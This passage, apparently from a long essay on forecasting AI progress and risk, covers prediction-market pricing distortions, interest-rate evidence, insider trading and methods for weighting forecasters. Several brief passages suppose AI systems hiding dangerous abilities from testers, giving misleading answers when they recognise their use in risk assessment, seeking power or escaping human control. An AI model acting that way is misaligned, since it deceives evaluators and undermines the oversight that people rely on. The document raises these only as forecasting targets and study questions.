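So some of the bias that Le found in distant contracts may come from locked-up money rather than bad judgement. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated how much, using Polymarket contracts that traded above 90 cents for at least a week and never reversed. Buyers of these nearly certain contracts behaved as if they wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year for waiting. Correcting prices for that return removed 48% to 88% of the underpricing of distant favourites but barely made the forecasts more accurate. More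 than 180 days from settlement, the Brier score improved only from 0.1070 to 0.1063, because most of the error came from uncertainty about the outcome.

Some contracts lock up less money than others. If three labs compete for a title that only one can win, someone who holds NO on two of them will collect at least a dollar. In some of these markets, Polymarket lets the holder exchange the pair for a dollar now and a YES contract on the third lab. With more competitors, the discount is spread across more contracts, and Gebele and Matthes found prices closer to a dollar in those markets. A contract on whether AGI will arrive by 2035 has no competing contracts to exchange, so its buyers have to wait for the full stake.

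### Paying people to wait

An exchange can shrink the gap by paying interest on open positions. In the example, suppose the price stays constant for ten years, the exchange pays interest each year on the position's market value, and traders reinvest the interest. The table gives the range of YES prices at which nobody trades, first for traders who would otherwise buy the 4% bond and then for traders who expect 10% a year from shares.

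| Interest on the position | Alternative earns 4% | Alternative earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 to 73 cents | 23 to 85 cents |
| 3.5% | 57 to 62 cents | 29 to 80 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents exactly | 31 to 80 cents |

Interest at the bond rate closes the gap completely for people who would otherwise hold bonds, and helps the others only a little. (Shares are risky too, so the last column exaggerates somewhat.)

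Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at 4.05%. In December 2026 it was paying 3.50% to US users with an average balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that gives access to several exchanges, was paying 3.13% in July. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026, 13 events qualified, all on politics or geopolitics and none on AI.

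Manifold, which uses play money, offers bettors both loans and interest. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a scheme that lends bettors back 1% of their remaining locked stake each day, which frees half the stake after about ten weeks. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced interest of 5% a year and let users borrow up to their entire net worth, with no more than 5% of it on any one market. These newer loans cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, so borrowing makes sense only for someone who expects to profit soon. Lending against real-money positions is harder. The Block reports that Gondor, which offers such loans on Polymarket, found that many positions could not support borrowing.

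Nobody can yet measure from real markets how well interest works, because too few long contracts have ended since it began. Maresca simulated it instead, with groups of ten AI traders betting on an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. The traders put 75% of their wealth into the market when the payout was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Interest raised the two-year figure to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. However, the delay had added only 0.72 percentage points of error, while an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted about six. The simulated traders could choose only between the market, a bond and a share fund, and a real trader who is good at forecasting has a better alternative than any of these.

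### Who stays in a ten-year market

Someone who can make 20% a year betting on questions that resolve within weeks would pay at most 10 cents for the YES contract that everyone agrees has a 60% chance. Interest at 4% raises that to 12 cents. The traders who have shown the most skill therefore have the most reason to avoid distant AI questions. The remaining bettors are people who have no better use for the money or have some other reason to bet.

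Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* describes a mispriced bet on the 2024 US election. In June, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, when the true chance was more like 1%. Betting against them was a fairly safe way to earn 16% a year. Neyman attributes the mispricing to traders wanting to keep their cash free for other bets.

Early sales can even move money from traders who are right to traders who are wrong. A comment on Neyman's post gives an example. A trader pays 97 cents for a contract that pays out if Jesus Christ doesn't return during the year. In November, the trader needs cash for a good bet on the New York mayoral race and sells the contract for 95 cents. The person on the other side, who had bought "yes" for 3 cents, sells it for 5 and gains the 2 cents that the first trader lost.

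Money moves from worse forecasters to better ones mainly at payout, so until a contract on AGI by 2035 resolves, traders' weights in its price come from their deposits and their winnings on other bets, such as football and elections. A trader can profit earlier by buying at 30 cents and selling at 60 after good news about AI, and keeps the money even if the optimism later proves mistaken. This rewards predicting other people's opinions. Some proposed markets do so deliberately by paying out based on their own late forecasts.

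### Contracts that nobody can collect on

Now suppose the contract pays $1 if AI has made humans extinct within ten years. A YES buyer who holds the contract will never collect, so YES is worth nothing except for resale. A NO buyer collects only if people survive, but the same is true of a bond buyer. NO pays $1 in every future where the buyer is alive to spend it, so it is as good as the bond when it costs 1/1.48 = 68 cents.

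The price a buyer will pay for NO doesn't depend on their own estimate of the risk. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% would both pay 68 cents, if both plan to save the money either way. Without interest on positions, the YES price can therefore sit anywhere from 0 to 32 cents, whatever traders believe. With interest at the bond rate, NO is worth a full dollar and the YES price falls to zero. Interest makes the price of an ordinary distant contract more accurate, but here it produces a price that implies certain survival and contains no information about the risk.

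Polymarket's contract on Christ's return in 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. Hardly anyone thought it would pay, and a commenter on Neyman's post noted that if it did, people would probably stop using money. Bettors still put $3.3 million on it, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). For months the price implied a chance of about 4%, roughly what one would expect from the cost of tying up money until the contract settled. A 4% price on an AI catastrophe could likewise reflect that cost alone or a real 4% chance.

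Some people buy YES anyway, to make a point. On Manifold, a few rich users have held the prices of some AI extinction markets where they wanted them, even though they would almost certainly lose play money. The price then depends on how much those users care about keeping it there.

### Letting the sceptic pay first

Someone who bets that AI will end the world can collect only before it happens, so the other side has to pay in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before January 1, 2030. The bet works like a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation.

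Yudkowsky's side of the bet reflects both his belief about the chance of doom and how much he prefers money now to money later. If he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, the bet would be worth taking only if the chance of doom were at least 50%. For someone who discounts the future by 2% a year, the threshold falls to 35%, and at 5.5% the bet is fair even with no risk of doom. Yudkowsky also gave the playful reason that Caplan had never lost a public bet, so betting against him might help the world survive.

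Taking Caplan's side is even weaker evidence of what someone believes about the risk of extinction. Caplan's other savings would also be worthless after an extinction, so he only has to decide whether 5.5% above inflation is a good return from a borrower who can be trusted to pay. Someone who puts the risk at 30% but saves for retirement anyway could take the same side.

The need for trust also keeps such bets small. A sceptic will pay only as much as the believer can credibly promise to return. Asking the believer to set aside $200 as security would defeat the purpose of the bet, which is to give the believer money to spend before the end. A pool that weighted people by the size of their prepaid bets would therefore weight believers mostly by their creditworthiness.

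### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

The same trade takes place on a huge scale whenever people borrow and save. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are therefore a forecast of transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises economic growth to around 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If enough of them thought either outcome was near, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term rates would rise today. In the standard model, the real rate is

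$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and g = 2%, the rate is 3%. A 20% chance of extinction over the decade, which is about 2.2% a year, raises it to 5.2%. If people expected growth of 10% a year and no extinction, it would be 11%.

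Long-term real rates were far below such levels when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. They pointed out that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. To support the theory, they gave evidence that real rates are higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth.

This avoids the worst problem of extinction contracts, since borrowers get their benefit before the end. But the formula adds growth and extinction together, so a high rate wouldn't show which one people expect. Government debt and central bank policy affect rates too. The model also assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates as the technology approached. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative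 AI?* (2025), found that long-term US bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this means that investors thought extreme growth or extinction less likely after the releases. It could also mean that the model leaves out something important.

Bond prices also weight views by money, and much of that money belongs to pension funds, central banks and insurers, few of which employ anyone to think about AGI. A small group with better information could bet on higher rates, but they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them in time, and they might have to pay for the position for years. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that the investors who hold most of the world's money aren't preparing for AGI, but much weaker evidence that AGI isn't coming.

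Share prices are even harder to interpret. A company that will pay $1 next year, growing by 2% a year, is worth about $33 to investors who want a 5% return. If AI doubled its profits but also raised the return they want to 11%, it would be worth about $22. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless count capital investment among the more informative inputs to AGI forecasts, because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That is reasonable for forecasting AI revenue over the next few years, but someone who builds a data centre can profit from selling ordinary chatbots and coding tools even if AGI never arrives.

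### What people actually bet on

Most of the money in AI markets is bet on which company is ahead. Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million of trading on which labs would have the top models on given dates, compared with $145 million on whether the US would ban TikTok. Pew Research Center (2026) chose ten Polymarket events on a wide range of topics for a study of Polymarket users, and the one about AI was on which company would have the best model at the end of April.

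AI questions that resolve within weeks avoid nearly all the problems of locked-up money, but their usefulness is doubtful. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI settles by the rankings on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the ones they prefer. Traders therefore have to predict which model voters will favor, and that may not be the most capable one. An Asterisk article by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, who now runs a forecasting company, concludes that the AI markets are too poor to help anyone make a decision. It also finds that heavier trading goes with greater accuracy in markets that last 90 days or more, but finds no significant relationship in shorter ones, which include the weekly AI contracts.

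AGI contracts depend on someone deciding that the event has happened. Solflare's contract, for example, pays on an announcement by OpenAI. Polymarket settles disputes through a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody objects within two hours. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. The best-documented complaints about UMA involve political markets. Commenters on Neyman's post describe a market on a minerals deal with Ukraine that settled as "yes" although no deal had happened. They say that four or five accounts hold most of the tokens, and they point out that UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority.

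That last rule could matter a great deal for questions about AGI. A voter who wants to match the majority can usually look up whether a bank failed, but if the question is whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, the safest vote is whatever the other voters seem likely to say. Traders who expect this will bet on how they think the vote will go. Those who fear a wrong decision will pay less for either side, in addition to the discount for waiting.

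### Insiders and interested parties

People at AI companies know things that outside forecasters can't, such as when the next model will come out and how it did on a benchmark. Their bets can make prices more accurate. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, students there bet on "no", and the price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos didn't attend. Across 41.6 million trades, informed traders moved prices most in markets about a single company or person, like this one.

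An insider's profit is a poor predictor of future accuracy. Someone who made a lot of money by knowing a release date in advance has more to stake on whether AGI arrives by 2035, but no special knowledge of that question. Outsiders may also stop betting if they suspect that the person on the other side already knows the answer.

In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets. That month Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. In May prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google (ABC News, *'Survival is at stake'*, 2026). ABC News also reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed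 that number in the first three months of 2026. Kalshi checks bettors' names against lists such as those of campaign staff, who may not trade on elections. In September the European Union's markets regulator still called prediction markets "rife with insider trading" (Hanke and Koppl, *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, 2026).

Hanke and Koppl worry more about traders who can influence the event itself, because everyone else then has to forecast what those people want. A contract that pays if OpenAI announces AGI is an extreme case. The people who decide whether to announce it could bet on the contract, and even if none of them do, other traders have to guess the company's intentions as well as its technical progress.

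Shareholders can distort prices without any inside information. Suppose an AI company employee thinks AGI by 2030 has a 50% chance and would triple their wealth by raising the value of their shares. If they maximize the logarithm of their wealth, an extra dollar is worth only a third as much to them if AGI arrives as if it doesn't. They would sell YES at any price above 25 cents to insure against AGI not arriving, which would push the price below their own 50% estimate. Another employee might buy YES to keep investors excited. Someone who sees only the trades can't tell what either employee believes.

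A side bet can also give people a reason to move the price in a thin market. Polymarket had a market on whether Christ would return before 2027, and in early 2026 a second contract opened on whether the price in that market would be above 5 cents on a certain day in February. The second contract attracted more than $665,000 in trades, according to InGame, and people began buying "yes" in the original market, where the price rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7. Polymarket publicized the increase. A company raising money on the promise of AGI would have far more to gain from a higher price in a market on AGI than those traders did.

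## Can early, checkable AI questions stand in for the distant ones?

AI questions that resolve within months can help with distant ones. They can serve as seed questions, to show which forecasters deserve more weight, or as early indicators, to give evidence about the distant event itself. The two uses need different questions. For example, a question about next quarter's chip sales might separate good forecasters from bad ones without changing how likely a catastrophe looks.

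### What a seed set for AI would need

Seed questions have to resemble the target questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used past changes in food prices as seeds and future changes as targets.

Questions about past changes are less suitable for AI, because a researcher may remember last year's benchmark scores. An analyst could instead ask about the next three months or about unpublished results, such as a new model's score on a private test.

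The set also has to be large enough. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's estimate that Cooke's method probably needs more than ten seeds, but each extra seed takes more of the experts' time. Extra seeds add little if one trend drives them all. Calleo shows that if the surprises on every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds is worth more than about 15 independent ones. With a minimum correlation of 0.1, the limit is about 37.

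A set for a panel on AI risk might therefore take two questions from each row of this table.

| Driver | Seed question, with an answer due within three months | Distant question it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How long a software task can the next leading model complete 80% of the time? | When will AI do most remote work? |
| Hardware | How much electricity will data centres in one US state use next quarter? | How much computing power will the largest training run use in 2035? |
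| Adoption | What share of firms will report using AI in the next official survey? | How many jobs will AI replace? |
| Security | How many newly found software flaws will attackers exploit next month? | How much damage will AI-enabled cyberattacks cause? |
| Behaviour | In what share of private test runs will a new model break its rules? | Will AI escape human control? |
| Politics | How many AI bills will US states pass this session? | Will governments restrict the most capable models? |

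Early, checkable questions resemble distant ones less as the distant outcomes become more extreme. Forecasting next quarter's electricity use is reasonable practice for forecasting hardware in 2035, but predicting how often a model breaks rules in a test is very different from judging whether AI will escape human control.

Results on seed questions about AI may also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Weights based on first-year results would have missed that difference. Sarma and colleagues call extending track-record weights to long-range questions an open problem.

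### Has anyone weighted AI experts this way?

No published study appears to have used Cooke's method to combine human experts' forecasts about AI. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* comes closest, using the method to weight language models by their answers to exam questions. The weighted models answered 85.85% of questions correctly with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. A rival weighting rule did better with five (86.52%) and worse with fifty (86.78%). Cooke's method therefore needed more than five seed questions per subject to beat the rival rule, even in a setting where seed questions are plentiful and closely match the target questions.

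*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by MIT researchers, shows how experts' views on AI risk are usually combined. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

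The study reports the panel's average probabilities. It had no seed questions, so it weighted everyone who rated a given risk equally, however well calibrated they were. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, with between 34 and 163 people rating each one. This is weighting by self-declared expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to work on a risk may be unusually worried about it. They also warn that their experts have no forecasting track record and may be less well calibrated than forecasters who have one.

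The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new measures against them. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. Seed questions would test whether such experts are calibrated, which the interval doesn't show.

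Some of these forecasts can be checked fairly soon. The other six risks were each above 5%, so the panel's averages imply that the expected number of the 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by September 2030 is at least two, however strongly the risks are related. The test is loose, because one event could count under several headings and there might be no catastrophe even if the forecasts are right. Still, if no AI catastrophe happens by then, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

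Smaller studies have had a better opportunity to use performance weights. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, uses the IDEA protocol, which allows such weights. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware. Starting from a 25% chance without AI, they raised the estimate to 30–35% with the language models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks on a benchmark.

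These estimates are plain averages. Only seven experts answered every question. Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two people who had misread the question, which in effect also gave them a weight of zero. A few seed questions in the same format might have exposed the misunderstanding earlier. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version of the approach, which again uses the IDEA protocol.

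A shortage of experts may be one reason for not using Cooke's weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might cause harm, such as biology. Cooke's method often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts, which is hard to accept when only seven were available. The shortage is also the reason for simulating experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built Delphi panels out of language models playing different experts, and proposed judging the panels partly by their calibration on related, verifiable quantities. This resembles using seed questions, but it tests the method as a whole.

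### Finding the questions that matter

An early indicator should change people's minds about the distant question. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding such indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method worked on the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

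The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability for the final question, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

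Those answers give each question a "value of information", which measures how much the forecaster expects to learn from it. A simple version of the calculation uses the Brier score. Suppose Ann thinks an indicator has a 30% chance of occurring. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if it does and at 3.6% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is

$$0.30 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.036 \approx 0.10$$

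If Ann has to forecast now, she says 10% and expects a Brier score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090. If she can wait to see whether the indicator occurs, she expects an average score of 0.080. Perfect knowledge would bring the score to zero, so the indicator provides about 11% of the largest possible improvement. If it had only a 1% chance of occurring, it would provide about 1%, even if its occurrence would alarm her.

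McCaslin and colleagues also express their scores as a percentage of the maximum. These were the five highest scores among the questions they compared with popular ones on forecasting platforms.

| Indicator | Resolves by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement | 2030 | 3.55% |
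| Deep learning revenue | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference.

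The scores come from only eight people, who made difficult forecasts quickly. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. The highest-scoring indicator doesn't resolve until 2050, so it is early only compared with 2100.

People also disagree about which indicators matter, so an event that changes one group's forecast may barely affect another's. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about extinction from AI and people sceptical of that risk. The worried group would learn most from questions about whether researchers can align AI with human goals. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments and would learn most from the development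 of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of harmful AI.

### What an early indicator can settle

Suppose Ben and Cal forecast the same indicator and the same catastrophe as Ann. Ben thinks the indicator is much more likely than Ann does but agrees with her about what would follow. Cal thinks the indicator is almost certain and nearly harmless.

| | Chance of the indicator | Catastrophe if it occurs | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
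|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 25% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Ben | 70% | 25% | 3.6% | 19% |
| Cal | 90% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

If the indicator occurs, it favours Ben over Ann by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.3 to 1. But both then put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, so their relative weights no longer affect the combined forecast on this question. They had disagreed about whether the indicator would occur, and that is now known.

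Cal forecast the indicator best, giving it three times the probability Ann did, and still puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. Nothing has happened to show whether 2% or 25% is right. But if a pool starts with equal weights and multiplies each by the probability that person gave to the indicator, Cal ends up with nearly half the total weight. The pooled chance of catastrophe is then 14%, compared with 17% under equal weights, and the drop comes only from how well each person forecast the indicator.

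Early scores therefore settle disputes about the path but not disputes about the conditional probabilities. Giving Cal more weight on the catastrophe question makes sense only if people who predict the path well also judge well where it leads. The XPT provides no evidence for this, since forecasters' short-run accuracy had no detectable relationship with their beliefs about extinction.

Adding stages to the tree can help. Suppose Ben's 25% comes from a 50% chance that developers lose control of a system within two years, once the indicator has occurred, and a 50% chance that catastrophe follows if they do. Cal agrees about the last step but puts the chance of losing control at 4%. Two years after the indicator, their disagreement will also have been tested, and a loss of control would favour Ben by 12.5 to 1. The final step still can't be checked in time. Track records become more useful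 as forecasters move more of their disagreement into the earlier steps.

This also makes it important to find out where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's chain of events and filling in one's own probabilities. If Ann did this with Cal's chain, she would see that they mainly disagree about what happens after the indicator. Forecasting platforms can ask for such numbers directly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks the public to forecast the extinction question, four indicators, and extinction conditional on each indicator. The series closes in 2100.

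### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Scoring long-range forecasts would be the best test of whether short-range skill lasts, but few people wrote down probabilities 25 years ago. Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, when he asked specialists and generalists whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and three colleagues published the scores in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

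Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This is some of the most direct evidence that early questions can stand in for distant ones, because a specialist advantage in forecasts of a few years was a sign that knowledge would still help in longer ones. But it compares subjects rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that the people who did best over five years also did best over 25.

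The level of accuracy is harder to interpret. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports that the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07 and says this "isn't terrible". But the questions were deliberately about things that rarely change. If 8% of the events happened, someone who said 8% every time would also score about 0.07. AI has changed quickly, so forecasters can't rely on the same stability.

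Earlier evidence was more discouraging. In Tetlock's previous research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and in 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. *Hurdles of using forecasting* also describes a review of futurists' predictions by the programmer Dan Luu. Futurists who applied one big idea, such as exponential growth in computing, to everything generally did badly even when the idea was right. The more accurate futurists knew their subjects deeply and had usually learned from past mistakes. This fits the advantage specialists had on nuclear weapons and suggests that seed questions for AI should test detailed knowledge as well as general forecasting skill.

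### Questions written by machines

Early questions are useful for weighting only in large numbers, and writing them by hand is slow. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has automated the work. Its system, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other AI agents then rejected any that were ambiguous, uninteresting or hard to check. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025 remained.

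Three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth stepped in when they disagreed. A human forecaster checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve or lost their data source, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. But outside forecasters accepted only about three-quarters of a sample of the questions without reservations.

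The questions did distinguish between stronger and weaker forecasters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, scored 0.179. Since 29% of the questions resolved yes, always forecasting 29% would have scored 0.206. Breaking questions into smaller ones also improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 on one set.

The researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI. The topics included Gaza, hurricanes and court cases, because the system took its subjects from the news. If given articles about AI instead, it could soon produce more than the 440 questions needed to detect a gap of 0.02 between two forecasters, but those questions wouldn't be independent. The researchers found that most questions on the same topic asked about different things, but the answers could still depend on a shared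 trend.

Large question sets also suit AI forecasters better than people. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,499 questions would need about 250 hours. To compare people with AI systems, researchers would have to give people a small sample, and luck would again be a problem.

### Testing on past events

Questions about the past are a quicker test because the answers already exist. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. A language model may have read about the event in its training data. A search engine may return an article from after the event, or an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also leak information, because a person writing questions today about 2023 will tend to pick things that turned out to be important.

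Bosse and colleagues dealt with the search problem by separating research from forecasting. An AI agent gathered evidence on each question in late October 2025, and the models later forecast from those saved notes and were told it was still October. A newer model can then take the same test without seeing later articles, as Gemini 3 Pro did with notes gathered by GPT-5. But a model still has whatever it learned in training, so the test would be worthless for a model whose training data included January 2026.

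This kind of test could be especially useful for distant questions. A model trained only on text from before 2015 could forecast the state of AI in 2025, and a researcher could score it the same day. The model would have learned from much less text than a current one, and its forecasts would still cover only one decade of AI history, in which one trend affected most of the answers. But the test could at least show whether the models that do best over three months also do best over ten years.

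### Can AI systems make conditional forecasts?

The conditional trees study needed more than 20 interviews and thousands of individual judgements, and McCaslin and colleagues name this labour as a main limitation. AI forecasters could make the judgements with much less labour if they were good at them. According to Alexander, the systems that struggled with conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 test seemed not to understand the concept fully. The researchers Alexander consulted think AI is still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but they expect gradual improvement, and better measurements within months.

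Conditional forecasts take many questions to test, since a forecast of what happens if an indicator occurs can be scored only if the indicator does occur. If each condition has a 30% chance, getting 440 scored forecasts takes about 1,470 questions, roughly as many as FutureSearch generated. The same limit applies to human panels. In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about the risks of AI under different scenarios for AI progress, and at most one of those scenarios will happen.

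Some mistakes can be found before any question resolves. If a system gives the indicator a 30% chance of occurring, and gives catastrophe a 25% chance if it occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't, its overall probability of catastrophe has to be 14.5%. If it answers 10% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Consistency is an easy test to pass, though, since Ann, Ben and Cal all pass it.

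*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises a different objection to using AI systems for this purpose, which is that they would be estimating the dangers of systems like themselves. More capable systems might also recognize when someone is using their answers to assess AI risk, and give misleading ones. The workshop's participants didn't rule out using AI for this, but they wanted human experts to oversee the results.

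A conditional forecast may also fail to show a government whether preventing the indicator would prevent the catastrophe. Ann's 25% means that catastrophe is more likely in futures where the indicator occurs, but rapid AI progress might cause both. To isolate the indicator's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in the indicator. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this by making a forecast for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten relevant factors, far too many for a human panel.

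We can't observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so the Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to see how the results differ. The game is much easier to forecast than the real world, but the gap between a system's ordinary forecasts and its causal ones might be similar in both.

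## Can forecasters be scored if the answer will never be known?

Few people alive today will see how a forecast about AI in 2100 turns out, and nobody will ever see what would have happened without a particular law. An analyst can still compare such forecasts with the same person's other answers, other people's answers, or a later forecast. The comparisons that require the fewest assumptions about people also provide the least evidence about who is right.

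### Answers that contradict each other

Some sets of forecasts can be improved without knowing the outcome. Suppose Ben gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and, later in the same questionnaire, gives no AGI by 2035 an 80% chance. The two should add up to 100%. The closest pair that does is 25% and 75%, and its total Brier score is lower (better) either way. It is 1.125 instead of 1.130 if AGI arrives by 2035, and 0.125 instead of 0.130 if it doesn't. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities can be improved like this.

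Coherence weighting uses the same idea to judge people. The analyst asks each person several logically linked questions, measures how far their answers are from the nearest coherent set (0.07 for Ben), and gives less weight to people whose answers are further away. In 2013 Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy reported that correcting people's answers and weighting them by coherence improved on the plain average by up to 30%. In a 2018 study of intelligence analysts, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami corrected each analyst's answers and then averaged them, cutting the average error by 61%, which includes the ordinary benefit of averaging. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that AI systems with more coherent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

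Incoherence is mostly a sign of carelessness or trouble with numbers, and that trouble can be severe when the probabilities are tiny. In a public survey connected with the XPT, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered estimates about a millionfold, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Nobody in that discussion knew how much the wording would affect experts or superforecasters.

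Among careful people coherence separates very little, because even someone who puts every risk at zero is perfectly coherent.

### Paying people by what others say

Suppose a regulator asks AI safety engineers whether any released system has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers. If such hiding is common, 70% of engineers will have seen signs that convince them. If it is rare, 30% will. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is common. Ann has seen the signs, so by Bayes' rule she puts that chance at 21% and expects 38% of the other engineers to say yes.

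The simplest scheme pays Ann if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Ann should then say no, because 62% of her colleagues probably will. Under this scheme, people who know their opinion is unusual can expect to earn less by reporting it honestly.

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The regulator translates Ann's answer into a forecast of a colleague's answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If Ann says yes, the forecast is a 38% chance that the colleague says yes, and if they say no, it is 32%. Ann's expected Brier score is 0.236 if they answer honestly and 0.240 if they lie, so honesty improves it by only 0.004. The regulator also has to know the 10%, 70% and 30% in advance to do the translation.

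Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids that requirement by asking everyone two questions: what they think, and what share of the others will say yes. Each answer then earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{share that people typically predicted}}$$

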